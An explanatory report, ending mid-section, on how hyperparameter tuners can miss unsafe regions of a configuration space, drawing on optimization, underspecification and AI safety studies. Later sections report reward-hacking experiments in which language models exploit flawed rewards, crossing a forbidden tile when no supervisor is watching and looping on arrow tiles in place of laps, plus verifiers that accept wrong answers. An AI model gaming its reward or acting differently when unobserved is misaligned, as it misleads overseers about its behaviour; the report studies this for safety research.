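# Hidden unsafe regions in a learner's parameter space, and how to map them

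## What are behavioural parameters, and what does tuning them involve?

*Behavioural parameters* are the adjustable settings that govern how a learner or an optimizer behaves, and somebody must choose their values. One example is the learning rate of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves those numbers. Another example is a chatbot's sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words. A *configuration* is one complete choice of values for all of a system's behavioural parameters.

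Developers usually pick a configuration by trying several, scoring each and keeping the best. A *tuner*, or meta-optimizer, is a procedure that does this. The score is normally a single fixed measure of how well the system does its task, and harmful behaviour affects it only if someone has included that behaviour in the measure. A tuner may therefore return a configuration that scores well but is unsafe, without anyone having checked. Few studies test this possibility directly. Research on tuning mostly measures performance, while research on safety failures often holds the settings fixed, so much of the case has to combine findings from both.

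### A learner and its tuner

A genetic algorithm is an optimizer that keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and makes random alterations. Its behavioural parameters include the population size and the rates of combination (crossover) and alteration (mutation). If an engineer uses it to lay out the components of a circuit, the genetic algorithm searches over layouts. A tuner placed above it searches over population sizes and rates, and has to run the whole genetic algorithm at least once to score a single candidate setting. *Investigating the Parameter Space of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sipper, Fu and colleagues, 2017) describes this arrangement as a hierarchy of problem, algorithm and tuner, which it takes from earlier work. It also distinguishes tuning, which fixes the values before a run, from control, which changes them during the run.

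The idea of using one evolutionary algorithm to tune another is almost fifty years old. Mercer and Sampson (1978), in *Adaptive Search Using a Reproductive Meta-Plan*, started from John Holland's "reproductive plans", an early form of genetic algorithm, and built a second evolutionary procedure, or meta-plan, to adjust the first one's parameter values. They were responding to the limits of Cavicchio's earlier, non-evolutionary meta-plan. Grefenstette (1986), in *Optimization of Control Parameters for Genetic Algorithms*, divided the system designer's problem into two levels, choosing a class of algorithm and then tuning its parameters. Grefenstette used genetic algorithms to find efficient genetic algorithms for a set of numerical problems, then checked the results on an image registration task, which involves aligning pictures with each other.

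These early searches were small. In one study of circuit layout that Sipper and colleagues describe, the tuner chose three whole numbers, with 8,000 possible combinations. Computers were slow, and testing each candidate required at least one full run of the underlying optimizer.

This report takes the term "behavioural parameters" from Pedersen (2010), *Tuning & Simplifying Heuristical Optimization*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton. Pedersen criticised how people chose settings by hand, because published advice rested on experience and coarse experiments, and researchers often skipped combinations they believed would do badly. Pedersen's tuner found configurations that performed very well despite violating the common advice. That result concerns only performance, but it shows that expert expectation is a poor guide to the untried parts of a parameter space.

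### How Pedersen scores a configuration

One of the optimizers in the thesis is differential evolution. It keeps a population of *NP* candidate solutions and makes a new candidate by taking the difference between two existing ones, multiplying it by a weight *F* and adding it to a third. A probability *CR* governs how many coordinates change. A configuration is thus a triple (*NP*, *F*, *CR*), and Pedersen scores it as follows:

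1. Set a running total to zero.
2. Run the optimizer, with this configuration, on the first benchmark problem for a fixed number of evaluations.
3. Take the best value found in that run, multiply it by a weight for the problem, and add it to the total.
4. Repeat until the problem has had *M* runs, then do the same for each of the remaining problems, *N* in all.
5. Return the total as the score of the configuration.

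If *g*ᵢⱼ is the best solution from run *j* on problem *i*, the score is Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*g*ᵢⱼ). The benchmarks are minimization problems, so a lower score is better. Pedersen used twelve of them, each with thirty variables, and fifty runs per problem. The longer of two budgets was 60,000 evaluations per run, so scoring one configuration at that budget takes 600 runs and 36 million evaluations.

The weights decide what the score rewards, so any single score contains a judgement about how much each kind of failure should count. Two of the benchmarks are Sphere, a very easy function, and Rosenbrock, a hard one. Random guesses average about 44,000 on Sphere and about ten billion on Rosenbrock, so Rosenbrock dominates a plain sum. Pedersen shows that dividing each result by the typical size for its problem reverses the bias. Suppose an optimizer reaches 0.01 on Sphere, which is acceptable, and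 1,000 on Rosenbrock, which is not. After the division, the good result adds 2.27 × 10⁻⁷ to the total and the bad one adds only 1 × 10⁻⁷. Pedersen found no simple solution, set every weight to one, and observed that this worked well enough in practice.

Pedersen also saves time by stopping early. Each run can only increase a candidate's total (a small correction guarantees this), so once the total passes the score of the best configuration so far, the candidate can't beat it and scoring can stop. This saved about 50% to 85% of the computation. However, it leaves only a lower bound on the true score of a rejected configuration, so a tuner's records are least informative about the configurations it rejects.

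When two behavioural parameters vary, the scores can be drawn as a surface. Pedersen held *CR* at 0.9, varied the other two over a grid, and found a smooth valley of good configurations near *NP* = 50 and *F* = 0.6. The hand-tuned values Pedersen had taken from the literature, *NP* = 300 and *F* = 0.5, did much worse. Pedersen calls such a surface a meta-fitness landscape, though the more general name is *performance landscape*. The computation needed to map one in full becomes very large as the number of parameters grows.

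### From optimizers to AI systems

The same arrangement is used for language models, programs that learn to predict text. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine tuners on a small language model with about 50 million weights. (Hyperparameter is the usual machine-learning word for a behavioural parameter.) They automatically extracted fourteen settings from the training script, including the depth of the network (4 to 24 layers), four learning rates, and the weight decay (0 to 0.5), which penalises large weights. Each trial trained a model for five minutes, and each tuner had 24 hours on one processor, with three repetitions.

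Their score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. Lower scores are better. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which uses the same score, computes it by summing the model's prediction error over the held-back text, then dividing by the text's length in bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2. The comparison by Ferreira and colleagues measured only performance. Its starting configuration scored about 0.991, and the best tuner, a hybrid of a classical optimizer and the language model Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.9739 on average.

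An AI agent can also do the tuning. In autoresearch, a coding agent edits the training script, runs it, reads the score and tries again. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes loops of hundreds of consecutive decisions "with no human watching", guided by a metric that is a fallible proxy for what the developer wants. In the single-agent version that *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* tests, the agent keeps a change only if bits per byte improves. The task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) let the agent change almost anything about training except the evaluation code. That rule guards against cheating, but it also means that anything the evaluation omits at the start stays omitted for the whole search. Each run in that setup also reports memory use, training time and a few other diagnostics,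 none of which concerns safety.

Some failures do affect the score. When a configuration ran out of memory, Ferreira and colleagues recorded a value of 100, far worse than any valid result. The better classical tuners came to avoid the regions where this happened. Two of them ran out of memory in 11% and 16% of trials, compared with 56% for random search. A model that trained without trouble and then gave harmful answers would have received no such penalty.

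A modern AI system has three kinds of adjustable quantity. One is the *training recipe*, the part of a configuration that developers set before training. It includes the learning rate, the order of the training examples and, for some methods, the number of sample answers the model generates for each prompt. A recipe can be much broader than fourteen numbers. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes architecture, data, schedules and losses (the quantities that training tries to reduce) among the parts of a recipe that can be changed.

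Deployment settings apply after training, when people use the model. They include the sampling temperature and the standing instructions that an operator places before a user's text. Anyone who runs the model can change these settings in seconds without retraining. They affect safety as well as style. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that temperature and the random seed used for sampling can switch a model between refusing and complying.

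The extreme case is the weights, the numbers inside the network that training produces. They are not behavioural parameters in the original sense. Sipper and colleagues explain that a neural network's connection weights are part of the model the algorithm is building, whereas the number of hidden layers is something the user sets beforehand. A tuner chooses settings of the second kind, and those settings, together with chance, produce the weights. Weights are still relevant because they also form a space in which every point is a system with some behaviour, and people move through that space deliberately, for instance when they fine-tune a finished model on new data. This space is much larger, with some 50 million dimensions even for the small model above, compared with fourteen for the space its tuner searches. A result about weights is at best indirect evidence about configurations.

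### The outer metric, the safety measure and the two landscapes

In this report, *x* denotes a configuration. The *outer metric*, *m*(*x*), is the fixed score that tuning is meant to improve, such as Pedersen's total or bits per byte. The *safety measure*, *s*(*x*), is a separately measured rate of unsafe behaviour, where higher is worse. In a typical example, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled, as judged by a second model.

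Now choose a limit *L*, the highest rate of unsafe behaviour that a developer will accept. The *unsafe region* is the set of configurations that exceed it:

*U* = { *x* : *s*(*x*) > *L* }.

The extent of the unsafe region *U* depends on the chosen limit and on the test used to measure *s*. A model that refuses all 440 requests in the test may still fail on kinds of request that the test leaves out. *U* could be one broad area, a thin strip or several separate patches.

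The *performance landscape* is *m* viewed as a surface over all configurations. The *safety landscape* is *s* viewed the same way, over either configurations or a model's weights. Even when both are defined over configurations, the definitions do not guarantee that a configuration with good performance is also safe. A tuner follows only the performance landscape. Mapping the safety landscape requires measuring *s* at many configurations, or measuring it at a few and estimating the rest with a *surrogate*, a statistical model that takes little compute to run.

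### One configuration, many outcomes

Two runs of the same configuration usually end differently, so *m*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) are not single numbers. Local unimodal sampling, one of the optimizers in Pedersen's thesis, has a single behavioural parameter. With that parameter fixed, fifty runs on the Rosenbrock problem ended between 71.4 and 839,108, with a median of 5,969, where the ideal is zero. A score that sums fifty runs is steadier than any one of them, but two scorings of the same configuration can still differ.

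Safety measurements also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on harmless instruction data, five times for each pairing of model and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about one billion weights, trained for four passes through the data, fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. If the limit were 80%, which is far too lax but serves as an illustration, the same configuration would pass with one seed and fail with the other. Some of this spread comes from training and some from randomness in generating answers, and the two compound at a nonzero temperature.

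How much each source of variation contributes can depend on the configuration. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares image generators trained on a dataset with 1.21% unsafe images and on one with none. For each dataset, the experimenters trained five models and generated 10,000 images from each model under five generation seeds. With unsafe images in the training data, the rate of unsafe output had a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points, and the training seed explained only 6% of the variance. With clean data, the standard deviation was 2.68 points and the training seed explained 55%. The difference between the two datasets was still distinguishable from the noise, but a developer who had estimated run-to-run variation on the first dataset would have badly underestimated it on the second.

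In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 language models and measured how often each failed to refuse. They attributed 49% of the variance to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later training, all with wide margins of error. This seed sets the order of the training examples. A developer can fix that order as part of the recipe or leave it to chance, in which case the recipe can produce many different models.

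Some apparent variation between runs comes only from the coarseness of the test. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two independent runs of one configuration with refusal rates of 20% and 40% after an attack. The gap is two responses, and a test this small cannot show whether the two models really differed.

A more careful definition treats *s*(*x*) as a distribution. A configuration then counts as unsafe if its average rate exceeds *L*, or if the probability that a fresh run exceeds *L* is greater than some small tolerance. The second version is stricter about configurations that are usually safe but occasionally go far above *L*, and it suits a developer who will train once and release the resulting model. It also takes more training runs to check, because each trained model is only one sample from the distribution, however thoroughly it is tested.

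## How can tuning against one metric hide an unsafe region?

A tuner that follows only the outer metric can miss an unsafe region in four ways. The metric may not measure safety, so configurations with equal scores can behave differently. The tuner tries few configurations, and most of those are near ones that already score well. The score is usually a sum or an average, so a rare bad outcome may barely change it. Many tuners also stop poor runs early, so they collect little data on the configurations they reject. All of this can happen even when the metric does not favour unsafe behaviour. A metric that does favour it causes a different problem, because the tuner then moves towards the unsafe region.

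### Equal scores can conceal different behaviour

Prediction error on held-back text is a typical outer metric for language models. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) describes a grid search over the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples in each training step. The search trains small models, with 100 million and 500 million weights, and measures their error on general text, mathematics and code. Two configurations could have the same error on all three and still produce models that differ in how often they help with dangerous requests, which the metric doesn't measure.

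D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied the general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), before chatbots were widely used. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the pipeline favors one of these models over another, so arbitrary details determine which one it returns.

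D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period *D*. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with *D* = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with *D* = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the predicted peak is about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair, and under 5% for the second. They show pairs whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. In their simulation, the result depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting procedure started.

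For neural networks, they used the following procedure:

1. Retrain the same model several times, changing only a detail that should not matter, usually the random seed.
2. Check that the resulting models score almost equally on ordinary held-back data.
3. Give every model a *stress test*, an evaluation designed to probe behaviour that the ordinary score leaves out. It may compare subgroups, change how the data were collected, or alter single inputs.
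4. Ask how much the stress-test results vary, whether the ordinary score predicts them, and whether the models differ systematically.

Fifty image classifiers that were trained identically except for their random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with accuracy on the distorted ones, so choosing the classifier that scored best on ordinary photographs would not have selected for robustness.

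The pattern recurred in medical systems. The performance of ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Fifteen models for predicting acute kidney injury had similar ordinary scores, but when the experimenters shifted the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more. Two of these models, which differed only in their seed, reversed their decisions mostly at different points in the patients' records. In a preliminary test, a model trained without time stamps matched the ordinary performance of the others, which suggests that the training task did not require them to use the time of day.

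The language experiments are the most relevant to AI safety. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights, five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times. On a task that involves working out whom a pronoun refers to, all hundred models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. They also measured how strongly each model's associations between gender and occupation correlated with American employment statistics. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, and its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.08.

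These stress tests measured robustness, stereotyping and reliance on hospital routine, but not how often a model assists with harm. They mostly varied the seed and kept the configuration fixed. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that varying the learning rate, batch size and similar choices would expose a far larger set of equally good models, and they recommend mapping that set systematically. Their experiments show that models with equal *m* can behave differently, but not whether *s* differs between configurations with the same *m*.

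In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models together, with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features of the input. Three of their models gave identical answers to most questions about a set of pictures while relying on different parts of the images. They conclude that, without further assumptions, researchers cannot use validation performance to select models that behave well on changed data, and that the usual practice of optimizing a single solution hides this ambiguity.

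*ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports training a Turkish chatbot with 151 million weights three times, using the same recipe but different seeds. One of the resulting models scored 80.2 on helpfulness and had 30 failures on a test about the model's identity. Another scored 81.2 and had 59 failures. Choosing between them by helpfulness alone would have selected the model with almost twice as many identity failures. An identity test is not strictly a safety measure, but the same problem could arise with one.

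The obvious remedy is to measure safety during tuning. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) varies a model's settings and its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to find configurations that reduce harmful responses and make responses more relevant. In an initial evaluation on Qwen3.5 0.8B, a small language model, the search significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses. Such a tuner can distinguish a safe configuration from an unsafe one with the same performance, but it can leave much of the space unexplored because it still searches for the best configurations.

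### A tuner tries few configurations, mostly near good ones

Even a tuner that ignores the scores and picks configurations at random leaves gaps. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formula for the chance that random trials reach every part of a space. With two parameters, divide the square of possible values into four quarters. A grid needs four trials to put one in each quarter. Four random trials do so with probability ¾ × ½ × ¼ = 3/32, or about 9%. (The review prints 3/32 for three parameters, but its formula gives only 0.24% in that case, with eight trials and eight cells.)

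More efficient tuners use earlier scores to choose later trials, so they cover the space less evenly. Bayesian optimization, a widely used method, fits a surrogate to the results so far and chooses the next trial by weighing a good predicted score against the surrogate's uncertainty. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, show that such a tuner tends to concentrate on promising regions and explore others less. The surrogate is usually less accurate where it has few measurements, so a developer who treats it as a map of the whole space may be misled about the regions the tuner avoided. Many surrogates also provide uncertainty estimates, which Moosbauer and colleagues use to separate regions where the predictions are reliable from those where they are not.

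A tuner that concentrates its trials near an optimum is more likely to miss an unsafe region elsewhere. Suppose the unsafe region covers 4% of a two-parameter square. A trial placed uniformly at random misses it with probability 0.96, so forty independent trials all miss it with probability 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%. If the tuner places only ten trials at random and the other thirty close to an optimum far from the region, only the ten can find it, and the chance of missing it rises to 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. To bring that chance below 5%, the tuner would need 74 random trials, or 296 trials in total if three quarters of them still went near the optimum.

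A trial inside the patch can reveal the danger only if someone measures *s* there. If the tuner records only *m*, the value looks ordinary, and more trials of the same kind won't reveal the danger either.

The example assumes that the patch is far from the optimum. If the patch were close to it, the thirty concentrated trials would be more likely to land in the patch than thirty random ones. Measuring *s* during an ordinary tuning run therefore checks the area around the chosen configuration reasonably well, but the rest of the space poorly.

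### Sums and averages absorb rare bad outcomes

A tuner needs one number for each configuration, and usually gets it by adding or averaging many results. Pedersen's score, for instance, combines 600 runs. Averaging reduces the noise that would otherwise lead the tuner to prefer a lucky configuration, but it also hides the difference between a small, steady failure rate and a rare, severe failure.

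Suppose training recipe A always produces a model that answers 1% of test requests unsafely. Recipe B produces a model with no unsafe answers in nineteen runs out of twenty, and one that answers 20% unsafely in the remaining run. Both average 1%, but if the limit *L* is 5%, only recipe B ever exceeds it. A developer who ran recipe B five times would have about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing no unsafe answers, in which case they would judge it safer than recipe A.

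Averages can hide bad outcomes within a single model as well. Fraser and colleagues asked their models for hate speech and used an automated scorer to rate the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1. For one Mistral model fine-tuned on harmless instruction data, the mean stayed fairly low, at around 0.3, but some answers were highly toxic. D'Amour and colleagues tested their five pretrained copies of BERT for social stereotypes. The overall scores varied less between copies than the scores for separate demographic categories did, so copies with similar overall scores can have different stereotypes.

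Rare failures also make an unsafe region harder to find by sampling. If configurations inside the 4% patch produce an unsafe model in only one run out of five, a random trial with a single training run has a 0.8% chance of exposing the patch (4% × 1/5), even if the developer measures safety perfectly. The chance that forty uniform trials all fail to expose the patch is 0.992⁴⁰, or about 73%. If only ten of the trials explore, that chance rises to about 92%.

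A developer can rank configurations by their average result and also record the worst result and how many results exceeded the limit. This takes little extra work because the tuner already has the individual results when it computes its score. The extra records preserve evidence of failures that occurred during the runs, though they can't reveal failures that never occurred.

### Stopping early leaves rejected configurations barely measured

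Pedersen uses the term *preemptive fitness evaluation* for abandoning a candidate once its running total exceeds the score to beat. Pedersen also reorders the benchmark problems during tuning, putting those that contributed most to the previous total first. Bad candidates then fail sooner, which saves more time.

The procedure was designed for speed, and its consequences for mapping are inferred from how it works. A rejected configuration has only a lower bound for a score, and because of the reordering, that bound may come from a single difficult problem. A performance landscape drawn from these records would be accurate where configurations perform well, but inaccurate in most other regions. A safety landscape would be worse if the safety test comes at the end of a full evaluation, because rejected configurations would never be tested for safety.

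In Pedersen's comparison of two tuners, local unimodal sampling spread its trials more widely than pattern search, which often returned to the same point. Local unimodal sampling also finished sooner, partly because early stopping worked better with it. Pattern search kept testing configurations whose scores were too similar to reject quickly, so it had to evaluate many of them in full. Local unimodal sampling therefore explored more of the space but tended to measure each rejected point less thoroughly.

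A developer who wants a safety map could run a short safety test before the tuner can stop a run, or let a random share of the trials run to completion. The early test may not be enough for neural networks whose training is stopped partway. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, the rate of unsafe compliance rose or stayed level as fine-tuning went from one pass through the data to five, so a test after the first pass could underestimate the danger of the finished model.

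### A metric that rewards unsafe behaviour is a different problem

In all the cases so far, the metric does not favour unsafe configurations. Suppose safe and unsafe configurations tie for the best score, and a tenth of the tied configurations are unsafe. A tuner that chooses among them arbitrarily returns an unsafe one about a tenth of the time, and a better tuner would not change this much. But if unsafe behaviour itself raises the score, the unsafe configurations score higher than the safe ones, and a better tuner is more likely to return one.

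D'Amour and colleagues draw a similar distinction between underspecification and what they call structural failure. They describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink may have carried medical knowledge missing from the rest of the image, in which case the best-scoring model would have to use it. That model would then do badly on new patients with no ink on their skin. Reward hacking, in which a learner exploits a flaw in the scoring, is also a structural failure, because the flaw makes the bad behaviour score higher.

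Wider sampling can uncover an unsafe patch that the tuner overlooked, but it doesn't fix a metric that leads the tuner into the patch. In that case the developer should measure *s* at the configuration the tuner returns, and then change the metric. D'Amour and colleagues argue that when the difficulty is underspecification, an added requirement need not reduce ordinary performance, because some of the equally good models already meet it. When the metric rewards unsafe behaviour, however, making the system safer lowers its score on that metric.

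### How much of a landscape do tuners leave unmeasured?

Dick and Lonsway (2026), in *EXATUNE*, measure how little of a space a tuner tries. Their software, ExaTune, lists every configuration on a grid and sends each one to a computing cluster as a separate job. Each job trains the model five times, testing it each time on a different held-out fifth of the data, and averages the scores. The software then merges the results into a complete map. The collection's eight maps cover a total of 285,080 configurations of classical methods such as decision-tree ensembles, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, mostly applied to small tables of data.

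Dick and Lonsway then gave four tuners 100 trials each on seven of the eight landscapes. Tuner results were not ready for the eighth, a support vector machine for recognising handwritten digits, which had 1,000 configurations and took 11 hours 44 minutes to map. The table shows how far the best score found by two of the tuners, random search and the popular package Optuna, fell below the best score on the map. A perfect score is 1.

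| Model and dataset | Configurations | Time for full map | Share covered by 100 trials | Gap, random search | Gap, Optuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, gestational diabetes | 4,862 | 23 min | 2.06% | 0.0017 | 0.0020 |
| XGBoost, maternal risk | 4,862 | 27 min | 2.06% | 0.0050 | 0.0030 |
| Ridge regression, diabetes | 8,316 | 3 h 9 min | 1.20% | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours, wine | 32,040 | 12 h 35 min | 0.31% | 0.0003 | 0 |
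| Gradient boosting, house prices | 51,480 | 14 h 26 min | 0.19% | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| Random forest, census income | 70,200 | 8 h 26 min | 0.14% | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| XGBoost, Titanic passengers | 112,320 | 55 h 50 min | 0.09% | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |

The average gap was 0.0022 for random search, 0.0015 for Bayesian optimization, and 0.0011 for both Optuna and Hyperband, a tuner that eliminates unpromising candidates early. So 100 trials were enough to find a nearly optimal configuration, even though the tuners left at least 98% of every grid unmeasured. A developer who looked only at the final score would have little reason to keep tuning.

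Dick and Lonsway go further and claim that tuners systematically miss unstable regions, secondary optima and interactions between parameters. The evidence for this is thinner. Much of it is the coverage figures, and low coverage does not by itself mean that a tuner has missed a region. For a given number of uniformly random trials, the chance of missing a region depends on the share of the space it fills. One hundred such trials would cover only 0.09% of the Titanic grid, but they would have a 98% chance of landing at least once in a region that filled 4% of it, or about 4,500 configurations. If the region filled 0.1% of the grid, the same trials would miss it about 90% of the time.

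The gestational diabetes map provides direct evidence. Its best configuration lies on a narrow ridge beside a steep drop in accuracy, and results in a second good area vary less between runs. Dick and Lonsway plotted 200 trials of random search and Bayesian optimization over the map and report that the tuners missed all of these features. They do not count how often tuners missed such features on the other maps.

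Dick and Lonsway also compared full enumeration only with methods built to find an optimum. A method built for mapping would place its trials differently and use them to predict results for the configurations in between. Moosbauer and colleagues recover some of the missing information from a tuner's own surrogate model, so Dick and Lonsway go too far in calling it "structurally unavailable to any optimizer by design".

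The experiments measured performance and its variation, but not safety. Only three of the seven parameters vary in the XGBoost maps for gestational diabetes and maternal risk. The running times include delays in the cluster's queue, but they understate the total computation because they are elapsed times for many jobs run in parallel. Dick and Lonsway consider enumeration feasible only for about six parameters or fewer, and suitable for classical models rather than deep learning. They recommend ordinary tuning for anyone who only needs a configuration to use.

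This was not the first large mapping effort, although Dick and Lonsway present it that way. In *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, Huang and Li (2023) had already used more than 7,000 hours of processor time to map more than 1,500 landscapes, with over 11 million configurations, for models that included image-recognition networks. They too measured only performance, and they chose grids to represent commonly used settings, so unusual configurations remain largely unexamined.

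### Does an unvisited region matter?

A developer normally deploys one configuration, but an unsafe region matters in three circumstances even if nobody ever uses the settings in it. The case for looking for the region is weakest when it also performs badly, since no tuner would recommend those settings.

Settings can change after tuning. Operators adjust the sampling temperature, and *The Instability of Safety* found that this can change whether a model refuses a request. Developers also carry settings over to systems they have not tuned. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* uses a grid search to derive a formula that predicts good settings for larger amounts of computation. The formula is based on a trend in prediction error, and it may recommend a configuration that no one has tried. The procedure does not test whether safety follows the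 same trend.

Results also vary between runs, so if a developer retrains the chosen configuration, the new model may exceed the limit even though the model from the tuner's single run did not.

A small change from the optimal settings may also cause a large change in behaviour. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two existing defences against harmful fine-tuning, SafeInstr and BEA, worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmfulness rose rapidly outside it. A developer who adjusted the learning rate slightly to improve performance could lose the protection.

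Cliffs may be uncommon, at least in performance. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that the prediction error of language models in pretraining has a single basin as the learning rate and batch size vary, with a stable plateau around the optimum. Huang and Li likewise found that most of their landscapes were fairly smooth, with the good configurations clustered together. This is reassuring if only *m* matters, but a developer concerned with safety may treat all the configurations on a plateau as interchangeable without having measured *s* across it.

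The objection holds when none of these circumstances applies, such as when a company trains one model, freezes its weights and deployment settings, and never reuses the training recipe. The company can then test that model directly. An unsafe region elsewhere in the parameter space doesn't affect how the model behaves, so the company would do better to spend the mapping budget on more tests of the model itself.

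## Do safety failures depend on training settings?

Safety failures depend on training settings in more than one way. Configurations with almost equal training scores can differ greatly in how often the model cheats, so a developer can't detect the cheating from the score alone. In other experiments, safety steadily worsens as the score improves, so a developer can anticipate the decline. To tell these cases apart, researchers must vary a setting and record both the training score and a separate safety measure. Several studies from 2026 do this, mostly with small models and artificial tasks.

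### Training on one reward while recording another

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is the outer metric. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, adds a hidden reward that reflects what the designer actually wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the puzzles into text and trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on the observed reward alone. The hidden reward serves as the safety measure, except that higher is better.

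The experiments used four training puzzles, and in two of them the observed and hidden rewards can differ. In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward penalises the crossing only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalises it. In Boat Race, the model earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect reward by stepping back and forth on a single arrow instead of completing laps. In the other two puzzles, Island Navigation and Distributional Shift, the observed and hidden rewards are the same.

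The rewards diverged at all four sizes in both Absent Supervisor and Boat Race. These are the approximate scores before and after training for the two larger models:

| Puzzle | Model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50 to +25 | −56 to +10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63 to +40 | −63 to +25 |
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24 to +22 | −23 to 0 |
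| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35 to +22 | −29 to 0 |

The first row covers only two of the three seeds because the third stalled. Budget limits also ended the 14-billion-parameter runs on these puzzles before they fully converged.

Hidden reward rose above the untrained models' scores in every row of Çağatan and Zhao's table. In Boat Race, though, it rose only about half as much as observed reward and ended far below the 50 or so that completing laps would earn. These scores suggest a milder conclusion than Çağatan and Zhao's claim that training fails to improve hidden reward and can degrade it.

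Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, here four, and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they found the exploit almost at once. They rarely or never tried the safe route, so training had little chance to reinforce it.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried several fixes, one at a time. They gave credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts, told the model to explore, and let it see its last ten moves instead of two. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. The bonus left the exploits in place at a strength of 0.01 and made the output incoherent at 0.1. The learning rate stayed at 0.000001 throughout. These experiments tested only isolated points around one configuration, so they cannot show how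 far the unsafe region extends. However, the same exploits appeared at four model sizes, which suggests that the region is not narrow.

### What a KL penalty does

Another setting that Çağatan and Zhao held fixed was the *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the starting model gives answer *y* the probability π₀(*y*) and the trained model gives it π(*y*), the divergence is

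KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

For a reward *r*(*y*), the best possible solution to that problem is a model π(*y*) proportional to π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β). Answers with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative odds never change. Suppose a starting model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer that the checker mistakenly accepts 5% of the time. The odds between them start at 8 to 1 and stay there for any β. As β approaches zero, the probability of rejected answers falls to zero, leaving 89% for the correct answer and 11% for the wrong one.

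In theory, then, training does not change a model's tendency to cheat among the answers that earn reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this as a baseline in *Wrong the Same Way* and ask why actual training departs from it. Actual training takes a limited number of steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and each step changes weights that the model uses for every prompt.

### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

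Li and colleagues worked with 64 multiplication problems, using the digits 2 to 9, and a network of only 101,706 weights. There are just 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. The program that checks the answers, called the verifier, accepts the correct answer to each problem and one chosen wrong answer. Several problems can share the same wrong answer. The variable *u* is the fraction of problems on which the verifier accepts it:

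*u* = *m* / 64,

where *m* is the number of problems that accept the answer. The verifier always makes exactly one mistake per problem, so changing *u* alters how the mistakes are arranged but not how many there are. A developer who chooses a verifier is also choosing *u*, usually without measuring it.

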